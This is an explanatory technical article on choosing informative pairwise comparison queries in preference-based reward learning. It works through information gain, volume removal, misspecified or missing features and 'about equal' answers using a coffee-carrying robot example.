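# Choosing informative pairwise queries when the dimensions of a reward function are unknown

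## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the ways its dimensions can be unknown

In preference-based reward learning, a computer program, called the learner, tries to infer a reward function from a person's choices between options. The reward function scores behaviour by how well it fits what the person wants, so a robot that has one can search for the behaviour that scores highest. Comparisons are useful because people often cannot steer a many-jointed arm through the motion they have in mind, or put a number on how good a motion was, but can still say which of two motions they prefer (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*).

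Most of these methods assume that the learner already has the right list of things the person cares about and only needs to learn how much each one counts. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers much of the robotics work, explicitly assumes that the robot can compute the relevant properties of any motion and only needs to learn the parameters that combine them. In a real kitchen or office, that list is often wrong or incomplete, and which question is worth asking depends a good deal on what is wrong with it.

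### A reward made of features

The usual model builds the reward out of features. A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as how far a cup stays from a person. For a robot the option is normally a trajectory, the whole sequence of positions and movements from start to finish. Write φ for the list of a trajectory's feature values and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is then

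R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

A feature's weight is how much the reward rises or falls as the feature increases. A positive weight on distance from the person means that farther is better, and a weight of zero means that the person does not care about distance. A reward direction, or dimension, is a feature or fixed combination of features whose value affects the reward.

The linear form is less restrictive than it seems. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library that gathers the main methods under one notation, lets the designer define features of the whole trajectory. One such feature could be the closest approach to the person, which no sum of moment-by-moment scores would express. A weighted sum can therefore describe quite complicated preferences if it includes the right features, so the difficulty lies in choosing those features.

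Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, past a laptop and a person. Its model has two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the person, both averaged over the route and measured in units of ten centimetres. The robot knows that distance from the laptop has weight 1. It does not know whether distance from the person has weight 0 (the person is indifferent to it) or weight 2 (the person cares twice as much about their own space as about the laptop), and it initially gives the two possibilities equal probability.

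*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a user who pushes a robot arm carrying a coffee cup away from a laptop that stands near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, though it has good evidence only about the laptop. If it keeps only its single best guess of the reward weights, it cannot tell which of these preferences is well supported and which it learned by accident. Losey and O'Malley therefore had the robot also track its uncertainty about each weight. A learner that uses comparisons needs to track its uncertainty too, so that it can ask about what it is uncertain of.

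### One turn of the loop

A comparison query shows two options, A and B, and asks which the person prefers. Subtract B's feature values from A's and the result is the feature difference, Δφ. Because the reward is linear, the reward difference between the options is simply w · Δφ. The standard assumption about how people answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing A a logistic function of that difference:

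P(A preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · Δφ))

When two options have equal reward, the person is equally likely to pick either. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the person picks the better option, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Mistakes are therefore possible under this model, and more likely when the options are close in reward. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* identifies the model as ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs, the answers as labels and the weights as coefficients.

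The formula uses only the difference between A's and B's features, so any feature on which they agree has no effect on the predicted answer. The size of w reflects both the strength of the person's preferences and how reliably they answer. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, but the model then describes a person who almost never makes a mistake. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, avoid this ambiguity by capping the length of w at 1 and representing the person's reliability with a separate factor. They also point out that the formula implicitly assumes the person attends to every feature when answering.

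The learner keeps a probability for each candidate w. Before an answer these probabilities are the prior; afterwards they are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

The learner multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The coffee robot asks the person to choose between two routes. Route A passes one unit farther from the person than route B does and one unit nearer to the laptop, so Δφ is +1 for the person and −1 for the laptop. The robot is considering two possible weights for distance from the person, 0 and 2, and starts with a probability of 50% on each. If the weight is 0, the reward difference is −1 and the chance that the person picks A is 27%. If the weight is 2, the reward difference is −1 + 2 = +1 and the chance is 73%. The person picks A. The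 robot multiplies each weight's starting probability by the chance of that choice under that weight, then rescales, so the weight of 2 now has probability 73%. If the person had picked B, that probability would have fallen to 27%.

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next turn. A second pair with the same feature difference and the same answer would raise the belief to 88%. This update assumes that the two answers are independent given w. That assumption is standard in the field but slightly optimistic, because a person who misreads the display once may well misread it again.

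Suppose instead that the robot had first asked about two routes equally far from the person, one of them a unit farther from the laptop. The person picks the route farther from the laptop with probability 73% whether the unknown weight is 0 or 2, so either answer leaves the robot's belief at exactly 50%. Answering still takes the person the same effort.

This matters because an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note in *APReL*. A learner that begins with a million equally likely candidates therefore needs at least 20 answers to single one out, even from a person who never makes a mistake. Real answers carry much less than one bit. The good question about the coffee, for example, reduced the robot's uncertainty by about a sixth of a bit, from 1 to 0.84. In a richer task, a driving simulator described in Stanford's course, the learned behaviour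 was erratic before any queries, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

Choosing the best whole sequence of questions is intractable in general. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), like nearly everyone else, therefore choose one pair at a time, considering only the next answer. For the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues computed 50,000 trajectories in advance by taking 5,000 random pairs of start and end points and bending the path between each pair in ten different ways. They set aside 60% of the trajectories for demonstrations and queries. The robot represented its beliefs as a sample of weight vectors. It scored possible pairs of trajectories by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty from one answer, and showed the pair with the highest score.

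Active query selection for robot rewards is usually traced to Sadigh and colleagues. Their method constructed pairs of continuous driving trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, and chose each pair to rule out as much of the space of possible weights as it could, a criterion known as volume removal. In simulated driving, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that chose their queries passively or did not construct them. The team then tried it with real users.

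"Origin" needs some qualification, because five years earlier *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) already had a learning agent choose which behaviour to show an expert next, for comparison with the best so far. The agent scored behaviour by a weighted sum of features, and learned a competent policy on two simulated test problems from a couple of dozen rankings. The aim was good behaviour more than an accurate reward. The agent also built its features rather than starting from a complete list. It grouped its sensor and motor readings into clusters, used the share of time spent in each cluster as a feature, and added new clusters as it encountered new situations.

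### Four kinds of unknown dimension

The coffee robot's problem is easy because both features are on its list and only one weight, with two possible values, is unknown. There are at least four ways a learner can know less than the standard methods assume.

The list of features may be complete but much too long. A camera system could give the robot its distance from everything on the desk, along with the height and tilt of the cup, and the robot would have to learn which of these the person cares about. In the simulated coffee task of *Asking Smarter Questions*, four features mattered and four were distractors, namely the distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A learner can examine eight features one by one, but with thousands it has to use the fact that most of the weights are zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows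 that if only k of d features matter, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy can grow with k log(d/k), rather than with d as in classical estimation.

A shorter list of features can also cause trouble if earlier teaching left one of the weights unsettled. That feature is then underspecified, which is the coffee robot's problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a mirror image of that case. Someone demonstrates how to carry the coffee, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The laptop may not matter, or it may matter and the person had too much else to attend to.

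The demonstrations cannot show whether a feature had little weight or the person paid it little attention. In the model that Merker and colleagues use, each feature's influence on a demonstration is its weight multiplied by the attention the person paid to it, so the influence is zero if either factor is zero. Standard methods treat variation in a feature across demonstrations as a sign of low weight, so the robot may begin its comparisons with a false belief. If careless teaching had left the coffee robot only 10% confident in the weight of 2, it would need three answers in a row like the one above to make that weight the more likely one, instead of the single answer it needed from even odds.

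When a person judges options by a feature the learner cannot compute, the learner has to work out both what the feature means and how much it matters to the person. Suppose the person wants a robot to take a "safe" route. The robot can measure speed, height, tilt and every distance on the desk, but it can't determine from these measurements alone whether "safe" means moving slowly near people, never passing above the keyboard, or not approaching someone from behind. The person's choices depend on both unknowns, which makes them hard to separate. If the person prefers route A to route B, it may be because only A is safe, or because both are safe and A is better in some other way.

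Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, treat the definition as a concept to learn from examples, and aim to learn only enough of it to make a good decision. For example, if every route that could count as safe passes over the laptop, and the person cares more about the laptop than about safety, the robot can choose well without defining "safe".

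Last, a feature may affect the true reward but be missing from the learner's model. Suppose the coffee robot's model omits distance from the person, and the robot is trying to learn whether distance from the laptop has weight 1 or 3. The person's true weights are 1 for distance from the laptop and 2 for distance from themselves. They sit right beside the laptop, so a route one unit farther from the laptop is also one unit farther from them, and its true reward is 3 higher. A laptop weight of 3 therefore predicts their answers perfectly, and the robot becomes increasingly confident in it. When the person moves to the other end of the desk, the robot keeps the coffee far from the laptop but carries it close to the person.

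*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect with demonstrations instead of comparisons. People guided a robot arm to keep the coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for the body and learned to stay away from the laptop instead. When none of the robot's features correlated with the missing feature, every candidate reward was about equally improbable. This second failure is preferable because the robot can detect it. It is a case of misspecification, which means that no reward function the learner considers matches how the person answers.

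Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use the signal in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* to decide when the robot needs a new feature. When the robot's confidence that its features explain the person's input drops below a threshold, it stops adjusting weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature. No single method can serve all four cases, because comparisons and Bayes' rule can only shift belief among weights on features the model can already compute. An undefined word must first be defined, and a missing feature must first be added to the model.

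## What makes a comparison uninformative

The coffee robot's two questions took the same effort to answer, but the robot learned something from only one of them. To avoid useless questions, a learner has to identify them before asking. The standard way is to compute each question's information gain, an idea that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956.

### Information gain

To put a number on the expected fall in uncertainty, the learner needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is Shannon entropy. For an event with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

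h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 73–27 split has 0.84, and a certain outcome has 0.

Computing the fall directly is laborious. The learner would need a separate posterior for every possible answer to every question it is considering, and would have to measure the entropy of each one over all the weights at once. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by turning the calculation round. An answer tells the learner as much about the weights as the weights would tell it about the answer, so the learner can do the sums on the answer, which has only two possible values:

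information gain = h(average of P(A | w)) − average of h(P(A | w))

Both averages run over the candidate weights, in proportion to their current probability. The term to the left of the minus sign is the learner's uncertainty about which option the person will choose. The term to the right is the person's own expected uncertainty when answering, or how close to a coin toss the choice would be even if the learner knew the weights exactly. A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement because it favours questions on which the candidates give confident but conflicting predictions.

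A learner usually cannot average over every possible weight vector, so it draws M samples from its current beliefs. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues score each question with

information gain ≈ (1/M) Σₐ Σ_w P(a | w) log₂ [ M · P(a | w) / Σ_w′ P(a | w′) ]

where a runs over the possible answers, and w and w′ run over the samples. The expression in square brackets is one sample's probability for an answer, divided by the average probability over all the samples. If every sample agrees with the average, every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

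The coffee robot has only two equally likely candidates, so M is 2 and the formula is exact. In the earlier trade-off, route A is one unit farther from the person and one unit nearer to the laptop. The chance of choosing A is 27% under one candidate and 73% under the other, which averages to 50%. Dividing each chance by that average gives ratios of 0.54 and 1.46 for A. The ratios for B are the same two in reverse order, and the total is 0.16 bits.

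Merker and colleagues, among others, still use the rule, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models with learned parameters.

### Four ways to waste a question

The table repeats the calculation for several pairs of routes, with the robot's starting beliefs and the ten-centimetre unit unchanged.

| How route A differs from route B | Chance of A if the weight is 0 | Chance of A if the weight is 2 | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's expected uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
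|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 farther from the laptop | 73% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1 farther from the person | 50% | 88% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 1 farther from the person, 1 nearer to the laptop | 27% | 73% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 farther from the person, 4 nearer to the laptop | 2% | 12% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 farther from the person, 0.1 nearer to the laptop | 48% | 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
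| 3 farther from the person, 3 nearer to the laptop | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies. Information gain is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every candidate gives the same probabilities for the possible answers. A question can have zero or near-zero information gain in four ways.

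The simplest uninformative comparison is between two identical options. The robot cannot predict which one the person will pick, but the person has no reason to prefer either. The robot has one bit of uncertainty about the answer and would still have it if it knew the person's reward function, so it learns nothing from asking.

A comparison is also uninformative when the options differ only in ways the robot already knows don't matter to the person. Suppose there is an apple on the desk and the robot knows that distance from it has weight 0. If two routes differ only in how near they pass to the apple, their reward difference is zero under every candidate, so comparing them is as uninformative as comparing identical routes. If the apple's weight might instead be 0 or 2, the same comparison is worth 0.13 bits, because the answer helps the robot learn whether the apple matters. A learner that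 is unsure about many features therefore has to ask some questions that look wasteful only in hindsight.

Some comparisons are uninformative because the answer is predictable. If route A passes one unit farther from the person but four units closer to the laptop than route B, nearly everyone picks B, whichever weight they have. An answer of A would be informative, but it is so rare that the expected gain is only 0.03 bits. A question can also be worthless when its answer is uncertain. For the pair that differs only in distance from the laptop, the robot will guess wrong about a quarter of the time, but those errors come from the person's own inconsistency, so the expected gain is exactly zero.

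Finally, a comparison is wasted when its options differ too little for the person to judge. If the trade-off shrinks to one centimetre each way, the two candidates still favour opposite routes, but each by only 52% to 48%, and the information gain drops to 0.002 bits. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that knows only that the person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether they would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. An accurate answer would halve the range, but people cannot tell the two speeds apart.

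The trade-off pair yields more information (0.16 bits) than the pair that varies only distance from the person (0.13 bits). In both pairs, the candidates disagree by 2 about the reward difference between the routes, but that disagreement falls on different parts of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steepest where the options are equally good. With the distance-only pair, the reward difference is either 0 or 2, so the chance of choosing A is 50% or 88%. The opposing laptop difference in the trade-off pair shifts the reward difference to −1 or +1, which spreads the chances to 27% and 73%. Someone indifferent to their own distance would choose at random in the distance-only pair, but has a reason to pick B in the trade-off pair. An opposing difference of 4 shifts the values too far, to −4 and −2, where the curve is nearly flat.

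For modest disagreements there is a useful approximation:

information gain ≈ p(1 − p) · V / (2 ln 2)

Here V is the variance of the reward difference w · Δφ across the candidates, and p is the probability of choosing A at the average reward difference. V measures how much the candidates disagree, and p(1 − p) is largest when the average candidate is indifferent between the options. All three pairs that change the person's distance by one unit have a V of 1, so their estimates differ only because of p(1 − p). The estimates are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.03 bits, close to the exact values. Because V grows with the square of the feature differences, a pair with differences ten times smaller yields about a hundredth of the information.

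By the same logic, exaggerating a trade-off makes the query more informative. Tripling both sides raises the information gain from 0.16 to 0.72 bits, because under the Bradley–Terry model a bigger reward difference is always easier to judge. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people instead find very dissimilar options hard to compare, because they have no common ground for a comparison. Their model represents a person's ideal option as a point in the space of options, and the noise in judging an option grows with its distance from that point. Under this model, the most informative pair lies on either side of the current estimate of the ideal point, a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain.

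Trade-offs can also be hard in a way that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares a thousand strangers or their own mother. If the two considerations balance, the model treats this person like someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In simulations where people settled such conflicts in ways the learner had not assumed, the learner lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. Choosing a few centimetres of clearance around a laptop probably won't cause this difficulty, but the advantage of trade-off questions is less certain when both sides matter a great deal.

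### Volume removal and the identical pair

When Bıyık and colleagues wrote *Asking Easy Questions*, a popular choice in robotics was volume removal, the criterion that Sadigh and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It uses the intermediate step of Bayes' rule, before the learner rescales the candidates' probabilities. At that point they add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer has removed. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) choose the pair that removes the most volume under the less favourable answer:

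maximise, over pairs, the smaller of 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B)

P(A) is the learner's probability that the person picks A, averaged over the candidates. Since P(A) and P(B) add up to one, the best possible score is one half. A pair reaches it whenever the learner thinks both answers are equally likely.

Volume removal would be sensible if people never made mistakes, because each answer would then eliminate half of the candidates. A noisy answer only lowers the candidates' probabilities, and the score doesn't account for whether it lowers some more than others. For pairs, volume removal ranks questions exactly as the learner's uncertainty about the answer would. Information gain subtracts from that uncertainty the part that would remain even if the reward function were known. Houlsby and colleagues had already warned about selecting questions by uncertainty alone. This works when every measurement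 is equally noisy, because the omitted part is then constant, but with yes-or-no answers it can repeatedly select the noisiest questions.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options is among the best queries by this standard. Their version allows K options and maximises the expected volume removed. Answer i has probability P(i) and removes a volume of 1 − P(i), so the expectation is

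Σᵢ P(i) · (1 − P(i)) = 1 − Σᵢ P(i)²

The probabilities of the K answers add up to one, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. No query can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K of the probability in expectation. If all K options are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 1/K, so the overall probabilities are also 1/K and the query reaches the bound. For the coffee robot, the bound is one half. Either answer to a pair of identical routes halves the probability of both candidates, and rescaling returns them to 50% each.

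The published proof averages in a slightly different order, scoring each answer under the same candidate that generated it, but it reaches the same bound and the same conclusion about identical options. The paper also says that an ideal question, which splits the candidates cleanly and which anyone could answer with confidence, scores only as high as one that is impossible to answer. That claim is true only of the form above, which is the one the algorithm estimates from samples.

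Volume removal had still learned faster than competing methods in simulated driving, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to imperfect optimisation. The search for a pair of continuous trajectories has many local peaks, and the solver tends to stop at one of them. The two trajectories at such a peak often differ enough for the comparison to be informative, so a better optimiser would have chosen less informative queries.

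### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and, for each function, simulated a user who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. They used both criteria to choose queries from the same 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's sampled weights, averaged over the samples. A perfect match gives a value of 1.

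Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers, in which the simulated user picked the option with the lower reward. Bıyık and colleagues report that the average number of wrong answers was 6.0 under volume removal and 2.8 under information gain for the linear system, 5.3 and 3.5 for driving, 5.6 and 3.3 for tossing, and 5.1 and 3.5 for reaching. The reduction was most useful in the early questions. Adding an "about equal" answer, which removes the identical pair's advantage, improved volume removal, but it still did worse than information gain.

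However, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing pairs at random, so much of its lead over volume removal on this measure reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were. Information gain also learned faster when the researchers searched over continuous trajectories in the three tasks where that was practical, so the restriction to a fixed set of random pairs does not explain its faster learning.

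The user studies had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch arm. Each participant first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers, and then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, though the difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. At the end of the two simulated tasks, they saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and, on average, preferred the one from information gain.

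These groups are small, and they compared information gain only with volume removal, so they cannot show how much easier information gain's questions are than random ones. Easy questions may also mislead people into thinking that the robot has not understood what it has in fact learned, according to later research cited in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), an extended journal version of the work.

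### Choosing greedily, and when to stop

Bıyık and Sadigh state a guarantee for greedy volume removal, which chooses one question at a time. Given ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. With three times as many questions, for example, it removes at least 95% as much. But the volume removed is a poor measure of how much the learner has learned. Ten questions with identical options remove 99.9% of the volume, because each one halves what is left, yet they leave the learner's belief about the reward function unchanged.

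*Asking Easy Questions* claimed a matching guarantee for information gain, arguing that information gain is submodular (a question adds less to a long list of questions than to a short one). The 2020 version by Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim. Submodularity applies to lists of questions fixed in advance, but a guarantee for a learner that reacts to answers requires a stronger property, adaptive submodularity. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) define this in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* to mean that a question's expected benefit never rises as observations come in.

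Information gain violates it in the coffee robot example. When careless teaching has left the robot only 10% confident in the weight of 2, the trade-off pair has an information gain of 0.06 bits. If the person unexpectedly picks A, the robot's confidence rises to 23%, which raises the information gain of another pair with the same feature difference to 0.12 bits.

Golovin and colleagues studied a greedy learner that needs to know only which group of hypotheses contains the true one, and picks each test for its information about the group. They constructed problems with n hypotheses in which this learner needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best strategy. These problems rule out a general guarantee for this kind of greedy learner, but they reveal little about how it performs on ordinary problems. For the reward models that help train language models, *Towards Optimality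 in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different objective, with a bound on the number of labels needed.

A learner also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, in the same units as information gain, and have the robot stop when even the best available question costs more than it is expected to yield. They argue that several questions together can yield no more than the sum of what each would yield if asked now, so if no single question is worth its cost now, no series of questions is either. In simulations on the four tasks, with costs tuned on one set of 100 users and tested on another, the rule stopped the questions at close to the best moment.

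Like the withdrawn guarantee, the argument covers only fixed lists of questions. Suppose the earlier robot that is 10% confident faces a penalty of 0.06 bits per question, and every available pair has the same feature difference as the trade-off. One question yields slightly less than 0.06 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But it could ask once and continue only if the person picks A. That plan yields 0.095 bits on average, which exceeds its average penalty of 0.079 bits. The rule can therefore stop the questions too early, and the risk is greatest for a learner that is confident and wrong.

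The choice of query cost also affects which pair the robot asks about. One cost that Bıyık and colleagues tested is lower for pairs in which one feature differs much more than all the others, since a person may find them easier to interpret. In the coffee robot's units, that reduction would outweigh the trade-off pair's 0.03-bit advantage in information over the cleaner pair, so the robot would vary only the distance from the person.

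### The person in the formula

Every figure in these calculations comes from the learner's model. The formula subtracts the person's predicted uncertainty, which the learner calculates from the candidate weights and an assumed rule for how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as this model of the person. Their simulations could not expose this problem because the simulated users answered by the same rule that the robot assumed.

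A mistaken forecast of the person's answer can make a question seem more or less informative than it is. If the model overestimates how precisely people can compare options, the learner will ask about differences they cannot see. If the model lacks a feature that the person cares about, two options that differ only in that feature will look identical to the learner, even if the person strongly prefers one. An overconfident prior can also make useful questions seem uninformative. A coffee robot that starts out certain that distance from the person has weight 0 will compute zero information gain for every pair of routes, and if there is any penalty for asking, it will never ask about them.

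## What an answer should change in the learner's beliefs

If the learner's list of features is complete and the person answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, Bayes' rule determines how each answer should change the learner's beliefs. An answer about two options is evidence about only one number, the difference in reward between them.

### One answer, one direction

The weights enter the Bradley–Terry formula only through w · Δφ. Two candidate weight vectors with the same w · Δφ give the answer the same probability, so for any prior, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the odds between them exactly unchanged. The learner should therefore change its belief about w · Δφ, and about other things only where the prior linked them to w · Δφ.

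An answer about one feature can reasonably change the learner's belief about another if the prior correlates their weights, but the change is only as reliable as that correlation. Suppose the coffee robot asks ten questions about routes that differ only by one unit in distance from the laptop, and the answers split about evenly. If its prior treats the laptop's weight and the person's weight as independent, its belief about the person's weight should not change. If it starts out believing that people who protect their laptops also protect their own space, with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for each weight, the same ten answers reduce the variance of the person's weight to 0.82.

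Other links between the weights are unintended. For example, a common convention fixes the length of w at 1, as Bıyık and colleagues do when they draw their simulated users. If the robot then finds that the laptop's weight is 0.9, no other weight can be larger than 0.44, even if no question has varied the other features.

To follow beliefs over many answers, learners often approximate the posterior by a bell curve in several dimensions. It has a mean, which is the best guess at w, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records the uncertainty. The inverse of Σ is the precision matrix Λ, in which larger numbers mean less uncertainty. Stanford's course gives the update for one answer:

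Λ_new = Λ_old + p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the person picks A, and Δφ Δφᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th. This matrix adds precision along Δφ and none in directions perpendicular to it. So if the prior treats the weights as independent and equally uncertain, a direction that no query has varied keeps its prior variance, however many questions the person has answered. Only evidence other than these answers could justify changing that part of the prior.

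Which option the person picked does not appear in the precision update. It affects the mean:

mean_new ≈ mean_old + (y − p) Σ_new Δφ

where y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B. The more surprising the answer, the further the mean moves, and the weights that the learner is least sure of move most. If the laptop's weight has a variance of 0.1 and the person's weight has a variance of 1, an answer about a pair that changes both distances equally moves the person's weight ten times as far.

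The approximation works best when the belief has a single peak. It can only reduce uncertainty, whereas a real answer can increase it. For example, when an unexpected answer of A raises the robot's confidence in the weight of 2 from 10% to 23%, its uncertainty grows from 0.47 to 0.78 bits.

### Features that always change together

Suppose the person again sits right beside the laptop, so the two distances always change together, but this time the robot's model includes both. Every query then has Δφ = (1, 1). The robot starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each weight, and asks ten such questions. The answers split evenly, so p stays near 0.5 and each answer adds 0.25 to every entry of the precision matrix. With semicolons between the rows, the result is

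Λ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + 10 × 0.25 × [1, 1; 1, 1] = [3.5, 2.5; 2.5, 3.5]

Σ = [0.58, −0.42; −0.42, 0.58]

Along the direction (1, 1), the precision has risen from 1 to 6, so the variance has fallen to 1/6. Along (1, −1), which no query has varied, the variance is still 1. Each weight is an equal mixture of the two directions, so its variance is the average of 1/6 and 1, or 0.58.

The robot now knows the sum of the two weights fairly well but has learned nothing about how that sum is split between them. A sum near zero fits a person who cares about neither distance equally as well as one who wants the coffee far from the laptop and within easy reach of their hand. Even a million more questions of the same kind would only reduce each weight's variance to 0.5. A robot that fixed the length of w at 1 would do worse, because it would rule out the indifferent person without any evidence.

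Statisticians call such features confounded. The covariance of −0.42 means that if one weight is higher than the robot thinks, the other is probably lower. The variances alone don't show this, and their fall from 1 to 0.58 looks like progress on both weights. A learner that stored only the variances would therefore overestimate how much it knows about the split.

The robot needs a pair that separates the features. In the bell-curve approximation, a question reduces the robot's uncertainty by

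½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ Σ Δφ) bits

The product Δφᵀ Σ Δφ is the variance of the reward difference, so for small values this agrees with the earlier approximation for information gain. An eleventh question with Δφ = (1, 1) would yield 0.06 bits. A pair that changes only the distance from the laptop would yield 0.10 bits, and one that increases one distance while decreasing the other, with Δφ = (1, −1), would yield 0.29 bits. If the robot had divided its ten questions evenly between (1, 1) and (1, −1), each weight's variance would now be 0.29 instead of 0.58. A (1, −1) pair may not exist while the person sits beside the laptop, and the robot would then have to ask about a different arrangement of the desk.

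With many features, it is harder to see which combinations the questions have left out. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general measure called connectivity. For a linear reward, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, or roughly how much the comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. The paper's bound on the error of the learned reward is inversely proportional to connectivity. Connectivity is zero at the coffee robot's desk, so the bound does not limit the error there.

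They also measured connectivity in real data. They trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public preference dataset, and tested them all on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data, and their models ranked 74% and 75% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, ranked 78% correctly. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself ranked 82% correctly, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward differences between responses. The evidence is limited because there were only four datasets and one of them supplied the test, but it suggests that the connectivity measure detects gaps that the size of the reward differences would not reveal.

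### When the person says "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two routes has to pick one anyway in a forced comparison. Letting them say "about equal" requires a rule for how likely that answer is. Bıyık and colleagues introduce a minimum perceivable difference, δ, and use

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w · Δφ))

P(B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w · Δφ))

P(about equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A | w) × P(B | w)

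The three probabilities add up to one, and with δ = 0 the rule becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. According to the historical notes in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Glenn and David added such a threshold to a related model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper put it on the logistic scale in 1967.

With δ = 1, the value in Bıyık and colleagues' main simulations, a person answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the two options are equally good, 38% when their rewards differ by 1, and 22% when they differ by 2. The table shows what the coffee robot should conclude from each answer if it again starts with a 50% belief that the person's weight is 2 rather than 0.

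| Answer | Belief in the weight of 2, if A is 1 farther from the person | Belief in the weight of 2, if A is also 1 nearer to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 81% |
| About equal | 32% | 50% |
| B | 15% | 19% |

A tie is evidence about the size of the reward difference, not its sign. When only the distance from the person differs, the two candidates predict reward differences of 0 and 2, so a tie favours the weight of 0. In the trade-off, they predict −1 and +1, which are equally large, so a tie doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

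Discarding ties can therefore lose much of the evidence. Suppose the person doesn't mind how close the coffee comes, and the robot keeps asking about routes that differ only in that distance. Measured in log odds, about 63% of the robot's expected evidence against the weight of 2 comes from ties.

Bıyık and colleagues tested how ignoring "about equal" answers affects learning, using 100 simulated users per task. One learner used these answers, while another ignored them except to avoid repeating those questions. Using them made learning faster in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks and made very little difference in the abstract linear system. In another test, each user had their own δ between 0 and 2, and the robot had to learn it along with the weights. Offering "about equal" still worked better than forcing a choice, but the advantage was smaller than when the robot was given δ.

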